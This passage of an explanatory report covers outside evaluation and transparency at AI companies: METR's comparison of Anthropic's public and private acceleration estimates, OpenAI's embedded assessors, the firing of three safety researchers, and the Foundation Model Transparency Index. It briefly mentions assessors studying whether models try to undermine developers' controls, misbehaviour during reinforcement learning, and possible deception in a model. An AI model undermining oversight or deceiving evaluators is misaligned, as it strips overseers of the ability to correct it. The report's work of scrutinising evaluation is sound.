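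METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately, a difference that testing the released model would not have revealed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes that difference. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was accurate on Anthropic's central estimate, but it made the acceleration sound smaller and more certain than the company believed.

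Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower publication rights than METR. Constantin reports that Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic conceded that the money for evaluation should come from pooled or government sources, which don't exist yet. In October, it listed independence as a requirement for evaluators and wrote that they shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Accenture may meet that condition, but it still has a large financial interest in staying on good terms with Anthropic, an important customer and supplier.

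#### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
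| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second study, of monitoring, has preliminary agreement |
| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | Monitoring and correcting training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

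The public can learn more from some of the four arrangements than from others. Goodfire's looks more like specialist help for OpenAI than an outside review. Apollo's has the most detailed known rules on evidence, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe such limits an essential part of the pilot.

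Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will see at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but they cannot publish results about internal-only models. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the board of OpenAI's foundation. If Transluce found deception in another model like GPT-6.1 Astra, the public would not learn about it from these findings.

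That restriction makes an early look less valuable to everyone outside the company, but the committee may still act on a finding, and OpenAI's researchers may fix the fault before release. Transluce will also report what access it requested and which requests OpenAI refused, so outsiders will learn something about how open the company was even where they can't see the results.

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Other researchers made the same complaint about the whole programme. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with OpenAI employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches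 them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That is reasonable for a first attempt, and a six-week pilot is a sensible way to find out what works. But when Altman promised employee-like access in September, he did not mention a pilot. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and its choice of evaluators, but concluded that it did not meet that promise.

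### The dismissals at OpenAI

The limits on conversations with staff matter more because OpenAI announced the firing of three safety researchers between the September promise and the November agreements. On 9 October, it said it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

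Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they gave their own account to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The three write that OpenAI was developing its rules during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules in place at the time. Korbak was told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, according to Korbak's account reported by the Associated Press. Korbak answered that talking to METR was the job.

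The other two cases have less to do with evaluators. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable to monitors. According to the letter, senior people at OpenAI knew about this work, and Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting, opened a sensitive message by accident, and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the press.

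The two sides' accounts of Korbak's case could both be partly right. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still break a rule about how to do it, especially if the rules are changing. But OpenAI does not appear to have published the policies or the investigation's findings, so outsiders have no good way to judge the two accounts.

The effect of the dismissals on other employees doesn't depend entirely on who was right. The three wrote that colleagues were now afraid to speak and unsure where the limits were. An evaluator needs those colleagues because they know which logs to ask for and which tests the company skipped. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR, but OpenAI named METR as an embedded assessor about five weeks later. The approved lists and confirmation procedures in the November agreements give employees the clearer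 rules that the letter had asked for. They also mean that OpenAI will often know which employee told an evaluator something, which may discourage employees from sharing information that could embarrass the company.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Outsiders can publish transparency rankings without a developer's permission. The best known, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), is the third edition of a project that began in 2023. Foundation models are general-purpose models that other products can build on, so they include frontier models.

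The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. They cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power; the model itself and its release; and what happens when people use it. The researchers define each indicator, explain what would satisfy it, and give an example of a good answer. They then invite companies to report on their own practices. In 2025, they scored 13 companies and had to collect the information themselves for six, including Anthropic and xAI. Companies could respond to draft scores and disclose more before the final result.

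The average in 2025 was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the project's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. Anthropic earned nearly every point that OpenAI did, and some that OpenAI didn't.

The fall from 2024 partly reflects changes in the index. Wan and colleagues revised the indicators substantially and scored several companies, including xAI, for the first time. But some companies also disclosed less than before. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used in training, but a year later it no longer did. The scores predate California's disclosure law and all the restricted releases of 2026.

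One indicator covers the stages of a model's release. Seven of the 13 companies reportedly earned the point, a higher rate than the average score would suggest. A single point can't show how much a company disclosed beyond the minimum. Knowing that a model went through internal testing, a preview and a full launch is useful, but a reader of the disclosure checklist would also want the dates, users and safeguards at each stage.

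A high transparency score doesn't mean that what a company published is true. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, a scoring sheet, gave OpenAI a point for naming the software it uses to collect web pages for training and explaining how website owners can opt out. Somebody would have to test the software to learn whether it respects those requests. Safety claims need checking too. Microsoft at first clearly and publicly denied that it had tested GPT-4 in India, but the denial was wrong.

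A company can also score high without publishing enough to support its decisions. According to the index, companies often report safety and capability tests but explain too little for outsiders to repeat them, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by reading eight system cards and related reports closely instead of counting disclosures. Samadi looks for a chain of reasoning that an outsider can follow, from a measured ability to a threshold, a safeguard, the remaining risk and the decision to release. A document's length is not a reliable sign that it includes all these steps.

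Rankings also depend heavily on what they measure. AI21 Labs was among the top three companies in the 2025 index, with 66 points, but came second to last in the Silent Updates Scorecard of August 2026. OpenAI earned the most points on that scorecard but came second to last on the index among the six companies assessed in all three years. The scorecard covers changes to models in service, which OpenAI documents fairly well. A third of the index's points are for disclosing the resources used to build a model, which OpenAI mostly keeps secret.
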